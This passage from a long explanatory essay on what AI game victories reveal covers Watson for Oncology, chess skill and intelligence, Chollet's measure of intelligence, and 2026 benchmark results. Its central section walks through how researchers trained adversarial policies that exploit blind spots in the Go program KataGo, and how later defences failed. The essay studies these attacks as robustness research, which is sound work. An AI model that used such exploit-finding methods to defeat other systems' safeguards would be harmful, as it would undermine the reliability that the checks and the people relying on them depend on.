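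IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It took a patient's details and ranked possible treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a patient had severe bleeding and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was invented for a test, and there was no report that the advice had harmed a real one. According to the documents, the problem was the training, which had used a small number of invented cases and the preferences of a few specialists. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to doctors' comments.

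Published studies mostly compared the system's recommendations with those of local doctors, and agreement varied widely. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93 per cent agreement for 638 breast cancer patients in India, while Lee and colleagues (2018) found 49 per cent for 656 colon cancer patients in South Korea. In a Chinese study by Zhou and colleagues (2019), agreement ranged from 12 per cent for stomach cancer to 96 per cent for ovarian cancer. These figures do not measure whether patients lived longer. Nor does low agreement prove that the system was wrong, since doctors in different countries prefer different drugs. Even where agreement was high, the system may not have been useful, because a doctor gains little from a recommendation to do what he or she would have done anyway.

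IBM could point to better results in other medical work. Patel and colleagues (2017), at the University of North Carolina, gave Watson for Genomics the tumour mutations of 1,018 patients. In 323 of them, it found mutations that might guide treatment and that the hospital's experts had not identified. The Mayo Clinic reported that enrolment in its breast cancer trials rose by 80 per cent after it began using Watson to match patients to trials, though the clinic had introduced a team of screening coordinators at the same time. Both jobs are much more like answering a quiz clue than choosing a treatment is, because they involve searching a large amount of text for facts that fit a description.

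In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies. IBM's own account of Watson's work after the quiz lists banking, weather forecasts and satellite images, but no medical uses. By then the company had given the Watson name to many products, so their success is weak evidence for DeepQA in particular.

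### What the quiz had and the clinic lacked

*Jeopardy!* clues have known answers, so Watson's developers could run a new version on thousands of clues overnight and count its mistakes. They carried out more than 5,500 experiments in three years. A cancer treatment, by contrast, may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody learns what another treatment would have done for the same patient. Watson for Oncology's developers therefore used specialists' opinions as the right answers, although specialists disagree with one another.

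The format of the quiz also helped. Each clue gives the player all the information in a sentence or two, and the answer is usually a name or a short phrase. A patient's record may run to hundreds of pages of test results, abbreviations and notes by different doctors, and some of it may be out of date. A doctor has to decide what matters in the record, which is a skill the quiz didn't test.

IBM also had an archive, kept by fans of the show, of more than 150,000 past clues, with the answers and how contestants had done. Watson for Oncology, by contrast, had at most a few hundred training cases for a given type of cancer, and its developers had to invent them.

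These differences also explain why IBM could forecast Watson's performance on *Jeopardy!* but not in cancer treatment. The team knew what precision a *Jeopardy!* champion needed and could see how far each version fell short. IBM had no comparable graph for cancer treatment when it began making promises. Ferrucci and colleagues had acknowledged in 2010 that the quiz did not cover every aspect of question answering. IBM could have been more cautious and waited for medical tests as thorough as the practice games before announcing what Watson would do in hospitals.

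Computers did learn to answer open questions in plain language, but by a different method from Watson's. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 correctly answered about 71 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, without looking anything up. It had learned by predicting text and, unlike Watson, did not need separate programs to find candidate answers and score evidence. Someone who extended Watson's progress curve in 2011 might have guessed that machines would get much better at such questions, but could not have predicted this method from the curve. In 2023 IBM itself launched watsonx, a set of business products built around language models.

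## How reliable is superhuman play within its own game?

IBM ran into trouble when it moved Watson from the quiz to the clinic, a different task, but a program can also fail at the game it was built to play. In 2022 researchers trained a Go program that beats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, in almost every game, even though it loses to beginners.

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and many professionals and amateurs use it to analyse their games. Its strength depends on how much it searches before each move, which is measured in visits. A visit is one pass of Monte Carlo tree search from the current position down to a new one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, the best KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional. They estimated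 that it passed the best humans at about 128 visits a move, and that at 512 visits it was more than 600 Elo points above the world's top player.

### An opponent trained for one victim

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by playing well in general. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. They could enter any position and see which moves KataGo's network suggested, as anyone who downloads the program can, but they did not use the numbers inside the network.

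The training differed from self-play in three ways:

1. The adversary started from a random network and played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. In self-play, a program's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program would. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to guess KataGo's replies.
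3. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion, so the adversary first met early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more and more.

The first weakness the adversary found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for areas where enemy stones remained, so it lost. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000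 test games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four stones that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own stones. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. For more than a hundred moves KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and at move 189 the adversary closed the trap. In such games KataGo usually estimated its chances at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

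The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits a move. It won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, a search that would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, or about 10 per cent by a later estimate.

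More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from the adversary. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each at the last point where it could still have won. KataGo had erred in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. The finished adversary, however, had learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

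Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that form a closed loop. Such groups are very rare in normal games, so self-play provides few examples to learn from.

### The trick works on other programs

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those are low scores, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

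Human play provides better evidence that the programs share a weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else was running on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Pelrine did need a machine to discover the strategy, since strong players had used KataGo for three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness.

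### A circle that ratings cannot represent

The adversary is a poor Go player. One member of the team, a novice, beat it. The team also let the public play against it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results therefore form a circle:

- Amateurs beat the adversary.
- The adversary beats KataGo.
- KataGo beats professionals.
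- Professionals beat amateurs.

No rating scale that gives each player a single number, whether Elo or any other, can describe these results. If the player with the higher rating wins more often, the adversary must be rated above KataGo, KataGo above a professional, a professional above an amateur, and an amateur above the adversary, which would put the adversary above itself.

Elo ratings also show how large the contradiction is. The adversary's score of 97.3 per cent implies that it is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, which is itself more than 600 points stronger than the best human, so the adversary should be over 1,200 points stronger than any human player. But its games on KGS rank it several grades below the old program GNU Go, which Wang and colleagues estimate is about 2,070 points weaker than Lee Sedol. That would make the adversary at least 2,600 points weaker than KataGo,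 and it should then win about one game in three million.

The evidence that KataGo beats professionals is indirect. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues calculated KataGo's rating by adding up such differences in strength, which assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. Grace made the same assumption when she estimated how the October 2017 version of AlphaGo would have done against Ke Jie. The assumption fails for the adversary, which trained to beat a single opponent, but it is much safer for programs that learned to play good Go in general, so KataGo's advantage over professionals in normal games is not in serious doubt. The KataGo project also uses a variety of networks in its rating games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors".

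### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo looks easy to repair, because people can explain the trick that beats it to a novice in a few minutes, and Go has exact rules and a limited number of moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

From December 2022, Wu started some of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network limited to 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

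Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks. They found a different kind of attack that won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo would let the adversary capture two stones when all it could get in return was one stone. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbade KataGo from taking that stone, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead came back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, but had not learned to use that information here. The attack won much less often when KataGo searched more. Wu added examples of this attack and of a new ring attack to the training. Another ring attack won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

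The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary outside the arms race, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection.

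For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network KataGo then used with a vision transformer, trained from scratch. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu thought such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule could break down on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new network won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, which shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The adversary had used over four times as much training computation as this fairly small network, so the result is not evidence that the attack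 takes little computation.

| Version of KataGo or similar program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Two-stone attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
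| May 2024, more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but all three failed against newly trained adversaries. People find the ring attacks much alike and equally easy to stop, since the defender can usually capture the few stones inside the ring. KataGo's networks did not learn such a general defence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program then meets only opponents that share its blind spots. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it. The computation needed to find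 attacks is an obstacle, because the adversary's side of the arms race took 18 times as much as KataGo's.

Since those tests, KataGo has started moving to transformer networks. The first official version that supports them came out in July 2026, the main training run began to switch to them in August, and a transformer is now KataGo's highest-rated network. It is not known whether these networks still fall for ring attacks. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that a transformer is immune, and another group, whose work Tseng and colleagues cite, found that a hybrid of the two network types resisted the attack better but not completely. However, the 2024 transformer had far less training than KataGo's main networks and no practice with attack positions. Testing the new networks would require training a new adversary, since KataGo has repeatedly learned to beat old ones.

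### Does it matter if ordinary opponents never find the trick?

One could reply that KataGo is as strong as it ever was. People who play normal Go against it still lose, as they did before 2022, and the positions that defeat it rarely come up unless someone sets out to create them.

The reply is right about average-case performance, which is the expected score over the opponents a program usually meets:

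average = Σ q(o) × s(o)

A program's average performance is its expected score against each opponent, weighted by the share of games it plays against that opponent. Its worst-case performance is its lowest expected score against any opponent it might meet. Suppose KataGo scores 0.99 against ordinary players and 0.03 against players who know a trick that beats it. If one game in a thousand is against such a player, its average falls only from 0.990 to 0.989. If half the games are, it falls to 0.51.

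The weakness matters little to a professional who uses KataGo to analyse games, because what matters there is the average. It would matter a great deal in a tournament with prize money, because opponents would learn the trick and the share q would grow. Kasparov had expected the best players to study Deep Blue's weaknesses in the same way. In KataGo's case, a machine studied the weaknesses, and the people who then used the result did not have to be champions.

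A program can also end up in unfamiliar conditions without an adversary. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, which describes versions for special purposes, the official networks start to behave nonsensically on boards with more than about thirty lines a side. The rules are the same on boards of that size, and a version trained for large boards plays well on them.

Improving a program's worst-case play can also weaken its average play. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo lost 66 per cent of its games against the undefended 2022 version when both searched 4,096 visits, which made it about 115 rating points weaker. Wu used lighter training to try to avoid such a loss of strength.

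KataGo's results against people who play ordinary Go can still fairly be called superhuman. But the 2022 network was not superhuman against every opponent, and nobody could have learned this from its rating.

### Foreseeing a blunder

Pelrine could not have predicted where KataGo would play in an ordinary position, and he would expect to lose an ordinary game to it. But he expected it to defend its ring of stones too late, and he relied on that in game after game.

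This does not refute the argument that Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves, because that argument was about good moves, and predicting a blunder does not make a forecaster any better at finding those. Nor does it refute Yampolskiy's proof, which implies only that some decision of a smarter system is unpredictable. But neither argument shows that the decisive move in a game will be unpredictable.

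The adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves crudely, by assuming that KataGo did not look ahead at all, even when KataGo was using ten million visits a move. This was usually accurate enough, because KataGo's search did not correct its network's misjudgement of the ring. But Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary had lost and found that in four it had missed a chance to capture the ring, in some cases because its search wrongly assumed that KataGo would not defend.

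Deep Blue's results were easier to predict than its moves. With KataGo, someone who relied on ratings would have been almost certain that it would beat a 17-kyu player, and would have been wrong in 97 games out of 100, while someone who knew the trick could foresee the losing mistake. Practice games gave AlphaGo's and Watson's developers good forecasts, but they would not have helped here as long as the opponents were trying to play well in the normal way. Someone had to train a player specifically to find out how KataGo could lose.

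## Why does skill at one game not make a system good at other things?

KataGo's blunders came in Go, the one game it had trained for. Psychologists have found only a fairly weak link between people's skill at chess and their cleverness at other things. Yet people tend to expect a machine that beats a chess champion to be clever at other things too, because they would expect it of a human champion.

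### Chess and intelligence in people

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Across four broad mental abilities, such as short-term memory and reasoning about new problems, the average correlation with chess skill was 0.24, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.24 shows that about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill is associated with ability. On a scale like IQ, which has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, a player whose chess is one standard deviation better than another's would be expected to score about 4 points higher (0.24 × 15 = 3.6).

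Chess skill correlated more strongly with reasoning in young people (0.32) than in adults (0.11). Its correlation with full IQ scores was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. That figure rests on six results, and would have been 0.24 without one group of elite young players in which the better players had lower IQs. Studies of ranked players also tend to understate the link because everyone in them is already good at chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports a larger gap, about half a standard deviation, between people who play and people who don't.

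Clever people may be more likely to take up chess. To find out whether chess makes people cleverer, researchers have taught it to schoolchildren and tested them on other things. Across 24 studies, the children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in schoolwork and mental abilities. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites this as a sign that chess skills transfer. But nearly all the studies compared these children with others who were given no special activity, and any new activity can raise scores for a while because children are excited by it or expect to improve. Only one study gave the other children a different activity, and in that study the advantage of chess was 0.10 standard deviations.

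One study is weak evidence, but Sala and Gobet found the same pattern for music lessons, with far more comparisons. Children who took music lessons had an advantage of 0.25 over children who did nothing extra and 0.03 over children who did another activity. Sala and Gobet conclude that far transfer, the use of a skill in a field only loosely related to the one where a person learned it, is rare.

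According to an old theory in psychology, a skill carries over from one task to another to the extent that the two share elements. Someone who can drive one car can drive another because the pedals and the road signs are the same. A chess expert knows tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces by sight, but this doesn't help with algebra, where none of them occur.

### Hofstadter's guess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the human pattern to machines and guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depended on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not be limited to one game.

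The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, tested the guess against Deep Blue. The machine could only produce a very good next move. It could not talk about poetry, or even about chess. For example, it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one (it can't), or what checkmate is.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about a deeper point. Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak, which the machine could not do to him. But the adversary that beat KataGo found KataGo's weakness by trial and error, without stepping back in this way. So even finding an opponent's weakness does not require the general ability that Hofstadter had in mind.

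Hofstadter gave up the guess before Deep Blue had won a match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in February 1996, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted *New York Times* report. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In the same report, Herbert Simon was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it could discard useless moves as well as calculate. Whichever of them was right, Deep Blue couldn't do anything except play chess.

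The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking after all. One could make the same complaint about Hofstadter, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defends the critics. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for learning other things. A program's skill may come from its engineers instead, in which case it shows their intelligence. This explains why skill at a game is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. Chollet goes too far, though, when he writes that one can safely assume a strong human player is intelligent, because the correlation of 0.11 among adults does not support much confidence about any one player.

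People who call a victory in a game a step towards general intelligence may mean that the winning program can already do other tasks, that its builders' method will work on other tasks, or that AI as a whole will now advance faster. Hofstadter's guess was about the program, and for Deep Blue it was clearly wrong. A program that learns might do better at other tasks, depending on what it learns from and what it retains.

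### What a game gives a machine

The philosopher John Searle dismissed chess in 1996 as mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. "It's not like football or war," he said. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but in 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of the game. A computer can simulate whole games of both chess and poker without error, as often as its builders like.

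A program that plans ahead needs a simulator, software that works out what happens after each action. In chess the rules are fixed and complete, so the simulator is always right. Suppose a hospital simulator predicts the next event correctly 99 times out of 100. Over 80 events, about as many as the moves the two players make in a chess game, it has only a 45 per cent chance of being right throughout (0.99 to the eightieth power). A program trained in this simulator would learn to treat simulated patients, who might respond differently from real ones.

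A simulator also provides practice. AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself in around nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, or one four-hundredth as many. A robot that learned by handling real objects, at one attempt a minute, would need 84 years to match AlphaZero's total. It would also break things, which doesn't happen when a program loses at chess.

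The rules of a game determine who won, so no one has to judge the program's play. Most work has no such rules for judging success, as IBM found when it had to train Watson for Oncology on specialists' opinions.

Chollet argues that with unlimited examples, a program could master any video game with very little intelligence. It would only need to store situations, each with a good action next to it. When it met a new situation, it would look up the most similar one and do what worked there. This would not be practical in Go, which has more than 10^170 legal positions, because no computer could store a useful fraction of them. AlphaZero's network has to judge positions that are unlike any particular position it has met, so it does more than look things up.

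Chollet would call skill at one game local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. A household robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen would show what he calls broad generalisation. Practice does not necessarily produce the broad kind. Developers cannot generate perfect practice for driving, and he cites a finding that 30 million examples were not enough for a neural network to learn the task by imitation.

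### What is stored after training

AlphaZero's training produced separate neural networks for chess, shogi and Go. The chess network takes in an 8×8 board and gives a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves. The Go network takes in a 19×19 board and gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The chess network can't take a Go position as input because a 19×19 board is the wrong shape for it.

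DeepMind could have designed a common format for all three games, but training on chess alone would still have tuned the network to chess, for instance to how exposed a king is, and Go has no kings. The three systems shared the learning algorithm and the search, neither of which contains strategy for any game.

A system's skill may not carry over even to the same game with slightly different rules. In Go, White gets extra points for moving second, and AlphaGo Zero trained with 7½. If a tournament cut this to half a point, a human player would take seven points off White's expected score. AlphaGo Zero's network would give the same estimate of the winner as before, because its input includes the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it is, but not the extra points. The new rule would affect its play only when the search reached the end of a game. David Wu avoided this problem in KataGo by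 making the extra points part of the input and varying them during training.

In 2020 DeepMind researchers and Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, including one that bans castling, a move that brings the king to safety. They trained it from scratch for each variant. A network already trained on standard chess would probably have played the game without castling quite well, since most of what it had learned would still apply. Human skills, too, carry over best between tasks that share most of their elements.

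OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, but its skill was narrow even within that game. According to Chollet, it trained on 45,000 years of play yet could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet concludes that no level of skill at a known task can demonstrate intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's builders did, or they can give it enormous amounts of practice. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses the lengths of computer programs and averages over many tasks, but for a single task the idea is roughly

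efficiency = skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows at the start, and experience is what it learns from during training. Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. In this invented example, three learners take up the same unfamiliar game, and the difficulty is 1 for each of them:

| Learner | Skill | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
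|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 300 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Program with hand-written strategy | 95 | 9,500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Program trained by self-play | 95 | 50 | 949,950 | 0.0001 |

A tournament would rank both the hand-written program and the one trained by self-play above the person. But the person is 20 times as efficient as the hand-written program and 2,000 times as efficient as the self-play program. If the rules of the game changed completely, the person could learn the new version with a little more practice, while the hand-written program would need more work from its programmers and the self-play program would need another 950,000 units of experience.

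The person's lead depends on setting their priors at 300 units, which is hard to justify. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that evolution has encoded a billion years of experience in the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement. If the person's priors were set at about 800,000 units instead, the person would be no more efficient than the self-play program. Chollet deals with this by building tests that assume only knowledge people have from a very early age, so that people and machines can start from a similar point. His benchmark of abstract puzzles, ARC, is one such test.

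Others accept the distinction between skill and learning but doubt that it captures all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark like ARC may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when one only wants the task done. Someone who buys a chess engine to analyse games has no reason to care how many games it needed to learn, but that number matters when judging whether the engine's success is evidence of ability at other tasks.

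### The method spread further than the programs

In November 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used for anything outside board games. Later that month DeepMind published MuZero, which applied the same approach to games without being given their rules.

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator to tell it what position follows each move. MuZero learns a substitute, with a network that does three jobs:

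1. It turns what is on the board or screen into an internal summary, a list of numbers.
2. Given a summary and a possible action, it predicts the next summary and any reward.
3. From each summary it suggests promising actions and estimates the final result.

The search then runs on these predicted summaries. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. But it trained a separate network for each game, and each Atari game took about 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of play at normal speed. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points.

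DeepMind then applied the method outside games. In 2022 its AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) as a single-player game in which fewer steps meant a better score. For one type of arithmetic, it found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best method known until then.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied the approach to mathematical proofs. It writes them in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A proof step corresponds to a move, and an accepted proof to a win. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and a second DeepMind system solved a fourth. Their combined score would have earned a silver medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into Lean. AlphaProof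 then needed up to three days for some of them, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

These results are good evidence against the claim that game programs lead nowhere. But no system carried its skill at Go over to mathematics. In each new field, engineers had to find or build something like a game before the learning could start. Lean, for example, gives mathematics fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can practise proofs much as AlphaZero practised chess.

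Reinforcement learning on language models is less closely related to AlphaZero. A model writes out its solution to a problem, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests and rewards the solutions that pass. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's success rate on a US mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek had also tried tree search in the style of AlphaZero, but made little progress. A language model has far more ways to continue a text than a chess player has moves, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network that could judge a half-finished solution. The idea of learning from a reward that a computer can calculate did carry over, but it predates AlphaZero.

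This evidence is also biased, because laboratories seldom publish results from fields where a method failed. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof show that the approach can work outside games, but not how often it would work on a task picked at random.

### Does one victory bring the next one closer?

McDermott (1997) observed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people rushed to say Deep Blue's victory had no bearing on the future of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that such victories were weaker evidence of progress in AI than they seemed. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that AI research moves along a single line towards true intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

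In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the argument to more recent systems. She collected announcements that called Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps towards something much larger. She argues that a machine's success in a narrow field leads people to assume that AI as a whole has moved closer to general intelligence.

The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a small early success leads nowhere. In 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. It was still a step towards the moon, because engineers could build larger rockets on the same principle. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how the thing works and what would limit it. Deep Blue looks more like the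 monkey, since its evaluation function was of no use outside chess. GPT-3 was a better candidate for a step like Goddard's, because people could already give it many kinds of task in ordinary language.

Mitchell also warns against assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a computer. Moravec had noticed earlier that computers could do well at checkers or intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. So a machine's success at a task people find hard does not mean that machines will soon succeed at tasks that look easier.

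However, the tasks that are hard for machines change. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation as one of them, and ChatGPT appeared the next year. Someone who relied on her list would have underestimated the pace of progress in language, just as someone who relied on AlphaGo might have overestimated the pace in robotics.

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. In 1976 Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested naming it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it. Mitchell finds the same habit in the word "learning", because people can usually apply what they have learned in a new setting, while machines often cannot. She also quotes David Silver's remark that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of one match. Such phrases are convenient, but they make a number produced by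 a Go network sound like an opinion, and a listener may then expect the program to have opinions on other subjects.

The games give mixed evidence about how quickly success at one task leads to success at another. Deep Blue's victory did little to improve Go programs, whose next big advance, Monte Carlo tree search, came nine years later from a different idea. But after AlphaGo, DeepMind took less than two years to produce a program that taught itself three games. Another six and a half years passed before AlphaProof's result in mathematics. The gap was short when the new task closely resembled the old one and the same team had the tools ready.

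By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind again. In an interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he described watching machines reach one goal after another that he had thought unreachable, first chess, then Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even poetry. He said his core beliefs were collapsing and feared that machines would soon eclipse humanity. His guess of 1979 was still wrong, since the chess program could not discuss poetry and it took a different kind of system to write any. His new argument was about pace, and a run of successes at such different tasks is better evidence for it than any one match. But he listed only successes, and a full count would also include goals that machines had not yet reached, such as the housekeeping robots that Mitchell named among AI's long-promised technologies.

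## Do general-purpose models make success at one task more telling?

The successes that alarmed Hofstadter came from many different systems. A language model can use the same network to write a poem, translate it, prove a theorem and play chess, so a high score at one of these tasks might be better evidence of ability at the others than Deep Blue's victory was of ability outside chess. One way to test this is to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Chess is convenient for this because playing strength is easy to measure and few people choose a language model for its chess.

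### The highest scores of 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Its top level, Tier 4, contains the kind of problems that research mathematicians work on. When Epoch AI launched this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent for a new model. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, as the software company Vellum notes. But Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 87.8 per cent without that access, so the access can't explain most of the rise.

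ARC-AGI-3 continues the series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's ARC puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

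The set-ups differ in how much is kept from earlier in the game. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its actions back. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own model, which kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed that reasoning when it grew too long. At a low level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with OpenAI's features.

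ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, so 62.7 is the figure to compare with March's 0.50. But most of Astra's remaining errors in that harness came from how it had to store its memories, which OpenAI could fix without changing the model.

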